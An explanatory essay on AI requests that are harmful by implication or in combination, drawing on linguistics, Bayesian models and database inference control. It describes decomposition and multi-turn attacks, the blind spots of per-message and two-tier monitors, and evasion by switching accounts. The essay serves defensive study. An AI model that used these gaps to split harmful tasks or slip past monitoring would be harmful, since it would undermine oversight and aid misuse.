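# Requests to AI systems that are harmful only by implication or in combination

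## How a request can be harmful when none of its parts is

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, try to keep them from helping anyone commit a crime or injure themselves or others. That is fairly easy when a request states a harmful purpose, because the model, and any software that checks its work, can respond to the wording. Other requests contain nothing objectionable in any single part, but are harmful because of what they imply, what they assume, or what several of them add up to.

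Suggestion is the most familiar case. A man tells a shopkeeper that it is a lovely shop and that it would be a pity if it burned down. Every word is polite, but the shopkeeper hears a threat. Linguists use the term implicature for something a speaker means but does not say, and expects the hearer to work out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives a harmless example. Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers that she has to work. She has not said that she isn't going, but Alan infers it from her words, his question and the background knowledge that a party is not work. If someone asks a chatbot to polish the sentence about the shop, checking the request against a list of threatening words will not catch it.

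A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives the example "Have you cheated again?", which a person who never cheated cannot answer with a plain yes or no. According to the entry, the verb "stop" works in a similar way. Suppose a user wants a notice for the lobby asking when the new neighbours will stop stealing parcels. The notice accuses the neighbours of theft even though it only asks a question, and so would the denial "they have not stopped stealing parcels". Hearers often let such an assumption pass to keep the conversation going, which linguists call accommodation. A model that simply writes the notice also lets the assumption pass. Implied harm includes both implicature and presupposition.

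Assembled harm arises only when someone combines several harmless pieces or answers. Suppose a stranger asks one resident of a street when the family at number 12 goes on holiday, another whether the family has a dog, and a third who keeps the spare key. Each question sounds like small talk, but together the answers give the stranger most of what he needs to plan a burglary. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which people used language models at each step of fraudulent job applications. Drafting a cover letter and preparing for interview questions are harmless tasks, but here they were part of an attempt to get a remote job under a false identity. A decomposition attack divides a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. In a related method, the multi-turn attack, a user moves towards a harmful request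 over several messages of one conversation.

A skilled enough reader can find implied harm in the message itself. Even a perfect reader can't find assembled harm in a single piece, because only the pieces together are enough for the harmful goal. Better reading comprehension may therefore solve much of the problem of implied harm without making assembled harm any easier to detect.

### What counts as a piece

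Whether a request is harmful only in combination depends on what counts as a part. If each word is a part, every veiled threat qualifies. The parts may also be an image and its caption. A photograph of a front door and the caption "she gets home at six" are harmless separately but not together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company runs tests with disallowed requests that combine text and images in this way. It also describes difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, though the surrounding conversation can make it clear.

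The parts of a harmful request can be spread across separate conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes users who show subtle signs of harmful intent in one conversation and make related requests in another, where those requests look benign. OpenAI's threat model for cyberattacks also includes permissible steps that a user combines across sessions, accounts, products and tools, so a single account may contain only part of the attack.

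*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes monitors, systems that read an interaction as it unfolds and can flag or stop it. It defines a monitor by its view (which part of the record it reads), its cadence (at which messages it gives a judgement) and its scoring function (how it rates suspicion). A monitor that views only one message at a time cannot detect harm that emerges only from two messages together, however good its scoring function is.

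Engineering choices made before anyone considers safety can determine how much of a conversation a monitor can examine together. Some requests that reach GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's programming interface carry no persistent conversation identifier. One of the company's monitors still checks each request but cannot join them into a single trajectory or pause the conversation. That monitor checks for agents that exceed their instructions, not for misuse by people, but a misuse detector with the same input would have the same limits.

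Brown and colleagues conclude that detection needs a record for each user under a stable account. This requires a stateful monitor, one that keeps a record across conversations or accounts, and an attacker can try to escape it by changing accounts. Even a monitor that reads the entire history may miss the few sentences that matter. Pramod and colleagues cite work by Arike and colleagues (2026) in which monitors often did better when they read less.

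### The layers of a safety system

Developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this defence-in-depth.

Developers first train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, or to give only the safe part of an answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round the model's training.) The model normally works from the current conversation, so it can in principle detect harm that builds up there. OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it rates as higher risk, so the model refuses more of their requests.

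Guard models run alongside the main model and label a single message or answer as safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard and Meta's Llama Guard 4 do this by applying a written policy. Pramod and colleagues note that they tend to be tied to their own list of harms. An exchange classifier considers somewhat more context, since it judges a model's answer together with the conversation that led to it.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs such checks in two tiers. A fast classifier flags content that touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower reasoning model then classifies the flagged answer by type of threat and blocks it if the risk is high. In higher-risk uses, other classifiers also monitor patterns in the model's internal activity as it writes, and can hold back the text until another check is complete. Using two tiers saves computing power, but a fragment that appears to be about another topic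 would presumably never reach the second tier.

The next layer is monitoring of whole conversations, where the boundaries between products begin to matter. ChatGPT now carries some context from one conversation to the next in what OpenAI calls safety summaries. A specially trained model writes these short factual notes, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. In May 2026 they covered only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. By September OpenAI had also given its monitors more context for detecting cyber misuse, but only for high-risk users.

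Account review comes last. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a method that summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries together to find behaviour that looks "violative only in aggregate", such as automated influence operations. OpenAI sends an account that crosses a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The company may then add monitoring, restrict the account or ban it.

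Each successive layer takes in more information but tends to respond later. That is too late for some harms, such as data theft, because nobody can recall stolen data. OpenAI accepts some delay for biological weapons. It worries less about one answer slipping past one layer because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. That is plausible for laboratory work, but it would be a poor assumption wherever a single answer supplies the missing piece.

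### Measures of detection

A detector's recall is the share of harmful cases it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. Making the detector more sensitive raises both, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same setting. Pramod and colleagues report recall with the false-positive rate held below 10 per cent, because a company can stop or review only a small part of its ordinary traffic.

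AUC summarizes a detector's performance across all its settings. It is the chance that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In the same study, monitors that judged the content of the conversation reached only 0.52 on attacks hidden in tool results. A high AUC can still mislead, because two detectors with the same AUC may perform very differently at the strict settings a company would use.

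Neither rate tells a reviewer how likely a flagged case is to be harmful. That also depends on how common harm is, and Bayes' rule gives the connection:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\text{recall} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{recall} \times \text{base rate} + \text{false-positive rate} \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

Suppose 100,000 people use a service and ten of them are planning harm. A detector with a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent checks one conversation from each person. It catches nine of the ten and flags about 1,000 of the others, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged are planning harm. If half the cases in a test set were harmful, about 99 in 100 of the same detector's flags would be correct. Benchmark results therefore overstate how reliable a detector's flags are where misuse is rare.

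The rule also shows how much a record of earlier conversations helps. If the detector checks a second conversation from everyone it flagged, and its errors on the two conversations are independent, it will flag about eight of the nine wrongdoers again, along with about ten of the 1,000 others. Of the people flagged twice, 45 per cent are planning harm. But most of that improvement depends on the errors being independent. A toxicologist who sets off the detector once will probably set it off every week, so a second flag on her account adds almost no evidence that she is planning harm.

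Uplift measures the damage instead of the detection: how much better a wrongdoer does with a model's help than without it. Brown and colleagues calculate it as a difference between two success rates on the same harmful tasks,

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T),$$

where the first term is the rate that an attacker reaches with the help of a strong, guarded model and the second is the rate of a weak model that refuses nothing. If the weak model already solves the tasks, uplift is close to zero however often the strong model gives in. They found that internet searches and unguarded open models were enough for most existing safety tests, which therefore could not measure uplift at all. Their baseline is another model, and a person with a library or a laboratory might gain more or less than the formula suggests.

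### Meaning, intention and consequence

People arguing about these requests often fail to distinguish between what a message means, what its sender intends and what its answer makes possible. A novelist might ask a chatbot to improve a gangster's line about a shop burning down. The line conveys a threat, although the novelist is not threatening anyone, and a real extortionist could copy the request and use the answer.

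*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of intention separately from that of the task. Its benchmark has 115 sets of prompts. Within each set, the underlying task stays the same while the wording makes the purpose benign, malicious or dual-use (it could be either), so a model cannot score well merely by reacting to the topic. However, the benchmark varies only the intention that the words express. Someone lying about their purpose can send the benign version, and no test built from text alone can tell that person from an honest one.

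Two requests can suggest different intentions even though answering them would carry the same risk. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more like a plan, although a full answer to either would have been equally useful to a bomber. OpenAI responded with a training method that grades the answer. The reward is the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however innocent the question sounded. The underlying policy is based on whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. The user's stated intent still matters, and the model should refuse someone who says they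 want to blow up a building, even if they ask for general information that the policy otherwise allows.

Grading answers is a sensible way to deal with requests that disguise their purpose. It does much less to prevent harm assembled from several answers, because each answer can be acceptable on its own. OpenAI trained GPT-5 by this method. When Brown and colleagues asked it harmful biology questions, it answered about 1 per cent of them directly, but it answered 48.3 per cent of the smaller questions into which they had divided the same tasks.

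Linguistic theory can supply tests for what a message implies beyond its literal words, and security theory can establish which harms are undetectable to anyone who reads each piece separately. Labelled tests, controlled experiments and trials of detectors measure failures on cases already known to be harmful or harmless. Reports from systems in use describe actual misuse, but only the misuse that someone caught. Legal decisions show when courts have held someone responsible for a combination of lawful parts, and measurements of false alarms show how often attempts to detect harmful combinations flag harmless requests.

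## What linguistics says about implied and presupposed meaning

Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies meaning in context. Its account of implied meaning goes back to lectures that the philosopher H. P. Grice gave at Harvard in 1967. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) imagined two people discussing a friend who now works in a bank. One asks how the friend is getting on, and the other replies that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. With the last remark, the speaker says only that the friend has not been to prison, but suggests something more, perhaps that the friend is the sort of man who might steal or that his colleagues are treacherous. Grice invented the term implicature for what a speaker suggests in this way without saying it.

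### How a hearer works out the unsaid

Grice observed that conversation is usually a joint effort. The participants share some purpose, and each expects the others to contribute what that purpose requires at that point. He called this the cooperative principle and listed more specific maxims under four headings. Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the other person needs and no more. Under Quality, they should not say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for. Relation has the single maxim "Be relevant", and Manner covers clarity, brevity and order. Grice thought much the same expectations govern any shared task. For example, someone who needs four screws to mend a car expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

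A speaker who breaks a maxim quietly may mislead the hearer. A speaker can also flout a maxim, which means breaking it so blatantly that the hearer is bound to notice. The hearer then assumes that the speaker is still cooperating at some level, and looks for a thought that would make the remark a sensible contribution.

Grice's best-known example is a reference for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job. The letter mentions only the pupil's excellent English and regular attendance. The reader can reason that the writer taught the pupil and so must know more, that he knows the reader wants more, and that he is cooperating, since he took the trouble to write. The reader can then conclude that the writer has an opinion he is reluctant to put on paper, most likely that the pupil is no good at philosophy. The writer also knows that the reader can work this out, and does nothing to prevent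 it.

That last step is part of Grice's definition, under which a speaker implicates something only if he expects the hearer to be able to work it out. The hearer works it out from the conventional meaning of the words, the maxims, the context and his background knowledge, and assumes that the speaker has access to all of these too. A chatbot asked to correct the reference's punctuation may have only the words, and unless it can guess, it won't know what job the pupil wants or what such letters normally contain.

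### Cancelling and denying

An implicature depends on the assumption that the speaker is cooperating, so the speaker can cancel it without contradiction. "The knave stole most of the tarts" suggests that he left a few, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the speaker can still add that the knave stole them all. Similarly, the writer of the reference could explain that a colleague was sending a separate letter about the pupil's philosophy.

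Vagueness also protects a speaker. Grice noticed that any of several thoughts, perhaps an open-ended list, might make a remark sensible. The remark about prison could be about the friend or about the bank. If someone challenges the speaker, he can claim he meant the most innocent of these.

Rewording a sentence usually does not remove its implicature, because the hearer reasons mainly from what the speaker said. "It would be a pity if these premises caught fire" is as menacing as "It would be a shame if your shop burned down". Grice made an exception for implicatures that depend on the phrasing itself. For example, a reviewer who writes that a singer produced sounds closely matching the score of a song is insulting her, but the insult disappears if an editor substitutes "sang".

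Listeners don't have to believe a speaker who denies an implied meaning. *Communication and deniability* explains that denial is always possible in theory, because there is always some gap between a sentence and what a speaker communicates with it, but in practice some denials are far more credible than others. Cancellability is a fact about language, but deniability also depends on who is listening, what they know and what they would need to prove.

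### Presuppositions and loaded questions

A presupposition is harder to take back than an implicature. Someone who says "It's the knave that stole the tarts" accuses the knave and takes for granted that somebody stole the tarts. Denying the sentence or turning it into a question removes the accusation but still presupposes the theft, as with the notice about the stolen parcels. Linguists use such changes to test for presuppositions. The Stanford entry recommends trying several, because some inferences survive only one of them. For example, "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, but "Is the pie tasty?" does not. A speaker also can't cancel a presupposition the way he can cancel an implicature, so it is odd to say "The knave stole most of the tarts, but there was no knave."

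Stephen Yablo's *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* describes another test, which he adapts from the linguist Kai von Fintel. If a sentence takes something for granted, a hearer who did not know it can reasonably reply, "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know that." Someone told that it was the knave who committed the theft can protest that he had no idea there had been a theft. It would be strange for him to protest that he had no idea it was the knave, because that is what the speaker was telling him.

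Most hearers don't protest when a speaker presupposes something that hasn't been established. *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (Lewis, 1979) compares a conversation to a baseball game with a running score, part of which is whatever the participants take for granted at that stage. A batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, and his walking there doesn't turn three balls into four. But if someone in a conversation says something that requires a missing presupposition, the presupposition comes into existence at once, "provided that nobody objects". This process, called accommodation, explains why "All Fred's children are asleep, and Fred has children" sounds peculiar. The first half establishes that Fred has children before the speaker says so in the second.

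A loaded question relies on the same rule. *ZenGen* (2026), which catalogues social skills for language models, gives the example "When did you stop smoking?" If the person answers with a date, or even with "I haven't stopped", she accepts that she used to smoke. She can keep that premise out of the conversation only by objecting to it, because under Lewis's rule silence counts as consent. The catalogued skills include recognising a presupposition and challenging it when there is reason to.

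Suppose a user asks a chatbot which of his sister's lies to mention first in a letter to her employer. If the chatbot suggests an order, it accepts that she lied and helps him tell her employer so. Yet accepting a presupposition without comment, which linguists call accommodation, is usually the right response. Someone who asks when the chemist's on the corner closes presupposes that there is one, and a chatbot that queried every such assumption would be very hard to use. A detector therefore can't flag a request just because it presupposes something. It has to judge whether the presupposition is false or dangerous, which depends more on knowledge of the world than on knowledge of grammar.

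Sometimes the presupposition is the most important part of the message. A user who asks, "Who will look after my dog when I'm gone?" takes her own departure for granted. She may be emigrating, or she may be thinking of suicide. A reply that only lists kennels would overlook the second possibility.

Two of Lewis's other examples bear on long conversations. In one, a master tells a slave which actions are permissible, and the boundary of the permissible shifts to make whatever the master says about it true. This works because the master has authority. A user who writes "since we've agreed this topic is fine" is trying to shift the boundary without that authority, and a model that accommodates the remark like any other presupposition has given permission unintentionally. In the other example, "the cat" at first refers to Bruce, who is dashing round the room, but after Lewis has talked for a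 while about Albert, a cat in New Zealand, it refers to Albert. Similarly, a message such as "now tell me how to open it" gives a guard model almost nothing to base a label on if the model doesn't see the earlier messages.

### Insinuation, dogwhistles and ways to answer them

Grice assumed that people in a conversation share a purpose, which extortionists and their victims do not. In *Just saying, just kidding*, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp describes insinuation as using a harmless literal message to convey a risky unstated one. She quotes a 1926 newspaper report about robbers in Detroit who picked up a bank cashier on the street and asked after his children. They remarked that he had a nice little family and that it would be a pity if anything happened to break it up.

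Camp explains why such speakers get away with it by pointing to the assumptions that connect the two messages. The cashier infers the threat because he knows who these men are and why they have stopped him. If someone accuses them later, they can pretend they were having a different conversation, in which friendly men asked about a family. Everyone involved may know this is a pretence, but it is hard to prove which assumptions were in force. Camp adds that denial remains plausible only while the speaker's words, under some other reading, would have been a reasonable and at least minimally cooperative thing to say on that occasion.

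Elizabeth Fricker, another philosopher, holds that nobody can ever establish that a speaker insinuated something, because insinuation depends on private intentions. Camp disagrees. Her standard is how a reasonable speaker would expect a reasonable hearer to take the words in context. This is more useful for a safety policy because a reviewer can judge it from a record of the conversation, as courts must when they decide whether an article is libellous by implication.

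Indirectness alone is poor evidence of hostility. In *Insinuations, Indirect Speech Acts, and Deniability*, Antonio Monaco objects to theories that require an insinuator to intend to use the deniability, since some people hint only because it is more polite. Camp agrees that many hints are kind. People hint to show romantic interest or to criticise a partner's housework gently.

A hostile hint is hard to answer. If the cashier lets it pass, he accommodates it. If he says "That's not true", he denies that he has a nice family, because an ordinary objection applies to the literal message. Camp, drawing on von Fintel and the philosopher Rae Langton, describes how he can challenge the hidden message by blocking it: "Hey, wait a minute, are you saying that you'll hurt my children?" Blocking stops the assumption from slipping in unnoticed, but the cashier has now put the threat into words himself,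 and the robbers can reply, "You said it, not us."

He could instead insist on the literal meaning and ask what his family has to do with anything, or he could answer one hint with another. President Trump privately told James Comey, then director of the FBI, that he hoped Comey could let the matter of Michael Flynn go. Comey later testified that he replied only that Flynn was a good guy, which was his way of not agreeing to let the matter go.

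People also leave hints unchallenged to avoid a quarrel. MIT News reported in April 2026 on the philosopher Sam Berstler's account of groups that hold a courteous official conversation alongside a resentful unofficial one. In her example, Linda is angry that Brad has disclosed company secrets, but accusing him directly could lead to more recriminations than she will put up with. A chatbot has no career to protect, so it should have less to lose by challenging a hint. It can ask what the user wants the shopkeeper to understand by the sentence about the fire. The remaining drawback is that some users who meant nothing by it will feel accused.

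Dogwhistles are messages in coded language. Jennifer Saul, in *Dogwhistles, political manipulation, and philosophy of language*, divides them into overt and covert. The intended audience of an overt dogwhistle consciously understands it, while outsiders notice nothing. Grice described a similar case in which two adults speak obscurely in front of a child so that only they will understand. A chatbot that polishes a slogan for an extremist group may likewise miss the coded meaning.

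A covert dogwhistle influences people without their realising it. According to Saul, it lets a speaker manipulate them in ways they would resist if he did it openly, often through racist attitudes that they consciously reject. It is likely to fail if they notice it, unlike a veiled threat, which works only if its target notices it.

### When a veiled bribe pays

*The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) explains why people hint in terms of what they stand to gain or lose. In one example, a driver who has run a red light is wondering whether to bribe the policeman, who may be corrupt or honest.

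| The driver | Corrupt officer | Honest officer |
|---|---|---|
| says nothing | ticket | ticket |
| offers an open bribe | goes free | arrest |
| hints at a bribe | goes free | ticket |

Let $q$ be the share of officers who are honest, $c_0$ the cost of the bribe, $c_1$ the cost of the ticket and $c_2$ the cost of an arrest, with $c_0 < c_1 < c_2$. Suppose first that both kinds of officer are equally likely to act on a given remark, and that this likelihood rises in a straight line with its directness. Hinting is then never the best choice. The driver should say nothing if

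$$q > \frac{c_1 - c_0}{c_2 - c_0}$$

and should offer the bribe as plainly as possible if $q$ is smaller. With a bribe of $50, a ticket of $200 and an arrest that costs him $5,000, the critical share is 150/4,950, or about 3 per cent. An open bribe makes sense only where almost everyone is corrupt.

The result changes if the honest officer needs a more direct remark before he acts than the corrupt one does. Call the directness of the remark $d$, the corrupt officer's threshold $d_c$ and the honest officer's higher threshold $d_h$. The driver's expected cost is then

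$$y = \begin{cases} c_1 & \text{if } d < d_c \\ q\,c_1 + (1-q)\,c_0 & \text{if } d_c < d < d_h \\ q\,c_2 + (1-q)\,c_0 & \text{if } d > d_h \end{cases}$$

If nine officers in ten are honest, silence costs the driver an average of $200, a hint $185 and an open bribe $4,505. The hint is cheapest whenever some officers are honest and some are not, because at worst it leaves the driver with the ticket he would have got anyway.

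The argument depends on the gap between the two thresholds, which Pinker and colleagues explain well. Some honest drivers also ask whether they can take care of the ticket on the spot, without meaning to offer a bribe. An officer who arrested everyone who asked would make false arrests and be penalized for them, so innocent drivers who use the same words protect the guilty ones. A company has the same problem if it can catch more veiled requests only by also acting against customers who phrase honest requests the same way.

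The driver can also proceed gradually. He might begin by remarking on the lovely morning, then apologise, express his admiration for the police, ask about their benevolent fund and finally wonder aloud whether they could avoid the paperwork. At each step he sees how the officer reacts and can stop. A multi-turn attack on a chatbot works the same way, except that a user who misjudges a step can start again in a new conversation.

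When applied to chatbots, the formula implies that asking openly leaves a user no worse off than hinting if the worst result is a refusal, because $c_2$ is then no larger than $c_1$. Once the company starts to suspend accounts for open requests, $c_2$ rises and hinting becomes worthwhile. Penalties should therefore reduce open misuse but push some of it into forms that are harder to recognise. A fall in open requests would overstate the penalties' success, though that isn't a reason to drop them.

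In *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, Lee and Pinker extend the argument to everyday life, where people hint even when no money or arrest is at stake, because a rebuff would be embarrassing. The original paper also considers why people use hints that nobody could miss, such as an invitation to come up and see some etchings. It suggests that a plain proposition creates common knowledge, meaning that each person knows, knows that the other knows, and so on. After a hint, each may know what the speaker wanted without being sure that the other knows it, and they can go on as friends. An eavesdropper, such as a monitor reading a chat log, can also understand a plain statement but may miss a hint, which depends on the setting and the tone of voice.

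### How probable is the threat?

A model by Michael Frank and Noah Goodman (2012) shows how confident the hearer of a hint should be. They call it the rational speech act model, and at its centre is Bayes' rule, applied this time to meanings:

$$P(\text{meaning} \mid \text{words}) \propto P(\text{words} \mid \text{meaning}) \times P(\text{meaning})$$

The hearer multiplies the prior probability of each possible meaning by the chance that someone who meant it would choose these words, then scales the products to add up to one.

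Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of the strangers who come into a shop and start a conversation intend a threat, and that 30 per cent of those would use a line like "Nice shop, a shame if something happened to it", compared with 0.1 per cent of friendly visitors. Threats using such a line would then make up 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 of these conversations, and friendly remarks using one would make up 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00098. The probability that a stranger who says it intends a threat would be 0.006/0.00698, or about 86 per cent.

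If the visitor sells insurance, a friendly speaker is much more likely to say these words. If that likelihood rises to 0.02 and the other values stay the same, the second product becomes 0.0196 and the probability of a threat falls to 23 per cent, although the sentence hasn't changed.

The same calculation shows that a denial is weak evidence of innocence. Suppose the first visitor insists that he was only being friendly, as every innocent visitor and nine in ten extortionists would. His denial cancels the implicature grammatically, but it lowers the probability of a threat only from 86 to 85 per cent.

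In the full model the likelihoods come from a chain of reasoning, which *Assertion and Belief* (2026) sets out in its standard form:

$$L_0(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,[\![u]\!](s), \qquad S_1(u \mid s) \propto \exp(\log L_0(s \mid u))$$

Here $L_0$ is an imaginary listener who takes the utterance $u$ literally and rules out every state of the world $s$ in which it is false. The double brackets equal 1 if $u$ is true in $s$ and 0 if it is false. $S_1$ is a speaker who favours utterances that would lead this listener to the truth. The real hearer then uses Bayes' rule to infer $s$ from that speaker's choice of $u$.

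Suppose the knave is equally likely to have stolen all the tarts or only some of them, and a witness can say either "all" or "some". "Some" is literally true in both cases, so a listener who takes words literally still gives each case a 50 per cent chance. "All" makes that listener certain that the knave took everything. A witness who knows he took everything will therefore say "all" two-thirds of the time and "some" one-third. A witness who knows he took only part has to say "some". A hearer who takes these choices into account and is told "some" can conclude, with odds of three to one, that some tarts are left. The same reasoning applies in the shop. A friendly visitor has dozens of better ways to pay a compliment, so choosing this one is suspicious.

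Most messages to a chatbot are questions or instructions, which are neither true nor false. *Assertion and Belief* handles speech acts other than assertions by replacing literal truth with a rule for what a speaker may say when performing each act. A more serious weakness is that the basic model assumes the speaker is trying to be informative. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) treats this assumption as the model's main theoretical limitation and adds a variable for whether the speaker is honest or deceptive. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025) relates the model to older signalling games, in which a speaker chooses a signal to influence what the listener does, and the two may want different things.

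A listener can use the same calculation to learn about the speaker. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes versions in which the listener also infers how much the speaker knows or what he is trying to achieve. A listener who already knows the facts can infer the speaker's likely goal from his choice of words. For example, a shopkeeper who knows his shop is ordinary can infer from a stranger's praise what the stranger is likely trying to achieve.

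### Aims that the speaker hides

The extortionist wants the shopkeeper to understand him, whereas someone who divides a harmful task into innocent questions wants to hide its purpose. The stranger asking about the family at number 12 succeeds only if none of the neighbours sees why he is asking. Grice's definition requires a speaker to expect the hearer to be able to work out what he means, so the stranger is concealing the burglary, not implicating anything about it.

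On this argument, pragmatics covers insinuation and cries for help, while splitting belongs to the theory of plan recognition, the study of how to infer a person's goal from his actions, whether or not he wants it known. A shop assistant who sells one customer a crowbar, a torch and a balaclava would wonder about the customer's plans rather than what he meant by the purchase. The two fields partly overlap, because speaking is also a planned action. *Rationality, Cooperation and Conversational Implicature* describes a computer system, ViewGen, that plans and interprets speech acts in this way. But even there, a successful statement leaves the hearer believing that the speaker wants him to believe something, whereas the stranger wants nobody on the street to form any belief about his goal.

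The division is not always clear. One user who asks about her dog may be hoping that someone will ask what is wrong. Another may ask the same question and want nobody to notice that anything is wrong, in which case her words are a symptom rather than a hint. An extortionist who asks a chatbot to improve his line about the shop needs the shopkeeper to recognise the threat, but would probably prefer that the chatbot didn't.

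Defenders of a broader pragmatics can point to relevance theory, which Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson set out in 1986. It explains interpretation as a search for assumptions that would make a remark worth the hearer's attention. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) gives a probabilistic version with a worked example. Mary receives an invitation to coffee at six and replies without saying yes or no. The hearer expects her to accept or decline, and to be sociable even if she declines. Her words alone don't settle whether she accepts, so he looks for an unstated premise that would, and concludes that she doesn't want coffee. He then considers whether Mary could see that her reply would lead him to this conclusion, and whether she intended it to.

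The earlier steps don't depend on Mary's consent. Someone who heard all the stranger's questions could likewise ask what premise would make holidays, dogs and spare keys relevant to one person, and burglary would be one of the likelier answers. But the later steps, in which the hearer attributes the message to Mary, have no counterpart in the stranger's case.

Saul's covert dogwhistles are the stronger reply. They show that philosophers of language already study speech that works only while its audience fails to recognise what the speaker is doing, so pragmatics can't be confined to open intentions. But the parallel with splitting is incomplete. A covert dogwhistle affects people through its wording, whereas the stranger's question about the spare key has no hidden meaning that a better theory of meaning would help us find. He wants the ordinary answer, and a genuine house-sitter would ask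 the same question and get the same reply.

Bayes' rule still applies when a listener infers a speaker's goal instead of their meaning. Suppose one stranger in 10,000 is planning a burglary, and a burglar is three times as likely as anyone else to ask each of the stranger's questions. After one question, the probability that he is planning a burglary is about 3 in 10,000. If one listener hears ten such questions and each is independent evidence, the ratios multiply to $3^{10}$, or 59,049, and the probability rises to 86 per cent. If ten listeners hear one question each, each listener's estimate is still about 3 in 10,000.

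That figure is too high because the questions are not independent. A house-sitter has reason to ask all ten, just as a toxicologist's work can trigger repeated flags on one account. A careful burglar can also choose questions that innocent people ask just as often as he does. Each question's ratio is then close to one, so the listener's estimate barely changes however many the burglar asks, unless the combination itself is unusual.

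### Predictions for detectors

A detector given only the sentence about the shop has to give the extortionist and the insurance salesman the same score, however well it understands English. Once a model can follow the inference, information about who is speaking and to whom should therefore improve its judgement more than better language skills would. In *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) still thought that researchers had not adequately evaluated models' grasp of implied meaning, but much of the work they surveyed used models that are now several generations old.

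Rewording a threat is a simple way to test whether a detector responds to its implied meaning. An implicature normally survives a change of words, so a threat about "premises" that "caught fire" should score much the same as one about a "shop" that "burned down". If the score drops sharply, the detector had learned particular words rather than what they imply. Adding "only joking" or "for my novel" should also change the score little, because anyone can type these phrases. They are evidence of harmless intent only if people who mean harm seldom use them.

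Presuppositions are likely to produce another pattern of failure. Words such as "stop", "again" and "when" mark them in the sentence itself, so models should find them fairly easily. Deciding whether to object is harder, because developers train chatbots to cooperate with the person asking. A model that can name the false premise of a loaded question when asked about it will probably still go along with that premise when a user simply wants an answer.

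False alarms will probably most affect people whose work or daily life involves the suspicious words, such as insurers, crime writers, and people who have just received a threat and want to know what it means.

The theory predicts that if a harmful task is split into questions that innocent people ask equally often, a detector that sees one question at a time should have an AUC close to 0.5, however accurately it interprets each one. A much higher score on isolated questions would be a reason to suspect the test, because the people who wrote the harmful questions may have phrased them in a recognisable way that a real wrongdoer would have no reason to use.

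## What security theory says about combining harmless pieces

Long before chatbots existed, database designers faced the problem that answers to harmless questions can reveal secrets when combined. Suppose a firm keeps its ten employees' salaries secret but lets managers ask for totals. A manager asks for the total of all ten salaries and gets 612,000, then asks for the total without Anna's and gets 548,000. Neither total alone reveals much about any one employee, but subtracting the second from the first gives Anna's salary, 64,000.

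*Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlörer, 1983) calls the task of preventing such disclosures the inference problem. Researchers have worked on it since the 1970s, mainly to protect medical records and census returns.

### Trackers

The firm could refuse questions about very small groups, but it would also have to refuse questions about very large ones, because a total for nine people out of ten reveals the tenth person's figure. Suppose it answers only questions about two to eight employees, which rules out both of the manager's questions. He can still ask for the total for the five women, 282,000, and the total for the four women outside accounts, 218,000. The difference is again 64,000.

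Schlörer had discovered this trick, the individual tracker, which needs a new pair of groups for each victim. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, found a version that works on everybody. If a database of $n$ records refuses questions about fewer than $k$ or more than $n-k$ people, a general tracker is any group of between $2k$ and $n-2k$ people. In the firm, the five men will do. The manager asks for the total of the men plus Anna, 394,000, and the total of the women plus Anna, which is still 282,000 because she is already one of them. Between them, the two answers count everyone once and Anna twice. He can work out the overall total by asking about the men and the women separately, and taking it away leaves her salary. In symbols,

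$$q(C) = q(C \cup T) + q(C \cup \overline{T}) - q(T) - q(\overline{T}),$$

where $q$ is the total for a group, $C$ is the target, $T$ is the tracker and $\overline{T}$ is everyone outside it.

Stricter limits don't help much. A more elaborate method with two overlapping groups works until the system refuses about two-thirds of possible group sizes, which leaves the system of little use to anyone. Trackers are also easy to find. In a database of at least $4k$ records, one always exists if the records fall into at least $2k+1$ distinguishable classes. Schlörer found that ten characteristics were enough to tell apart 98 per cent of the records in a medical database. The variety that interests researchers therefore also makes a database easy to compromise. Denning and colleagues concluded that a database can't give exact statistics about arbitrary groups and also keep information about individuals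 completely secret.

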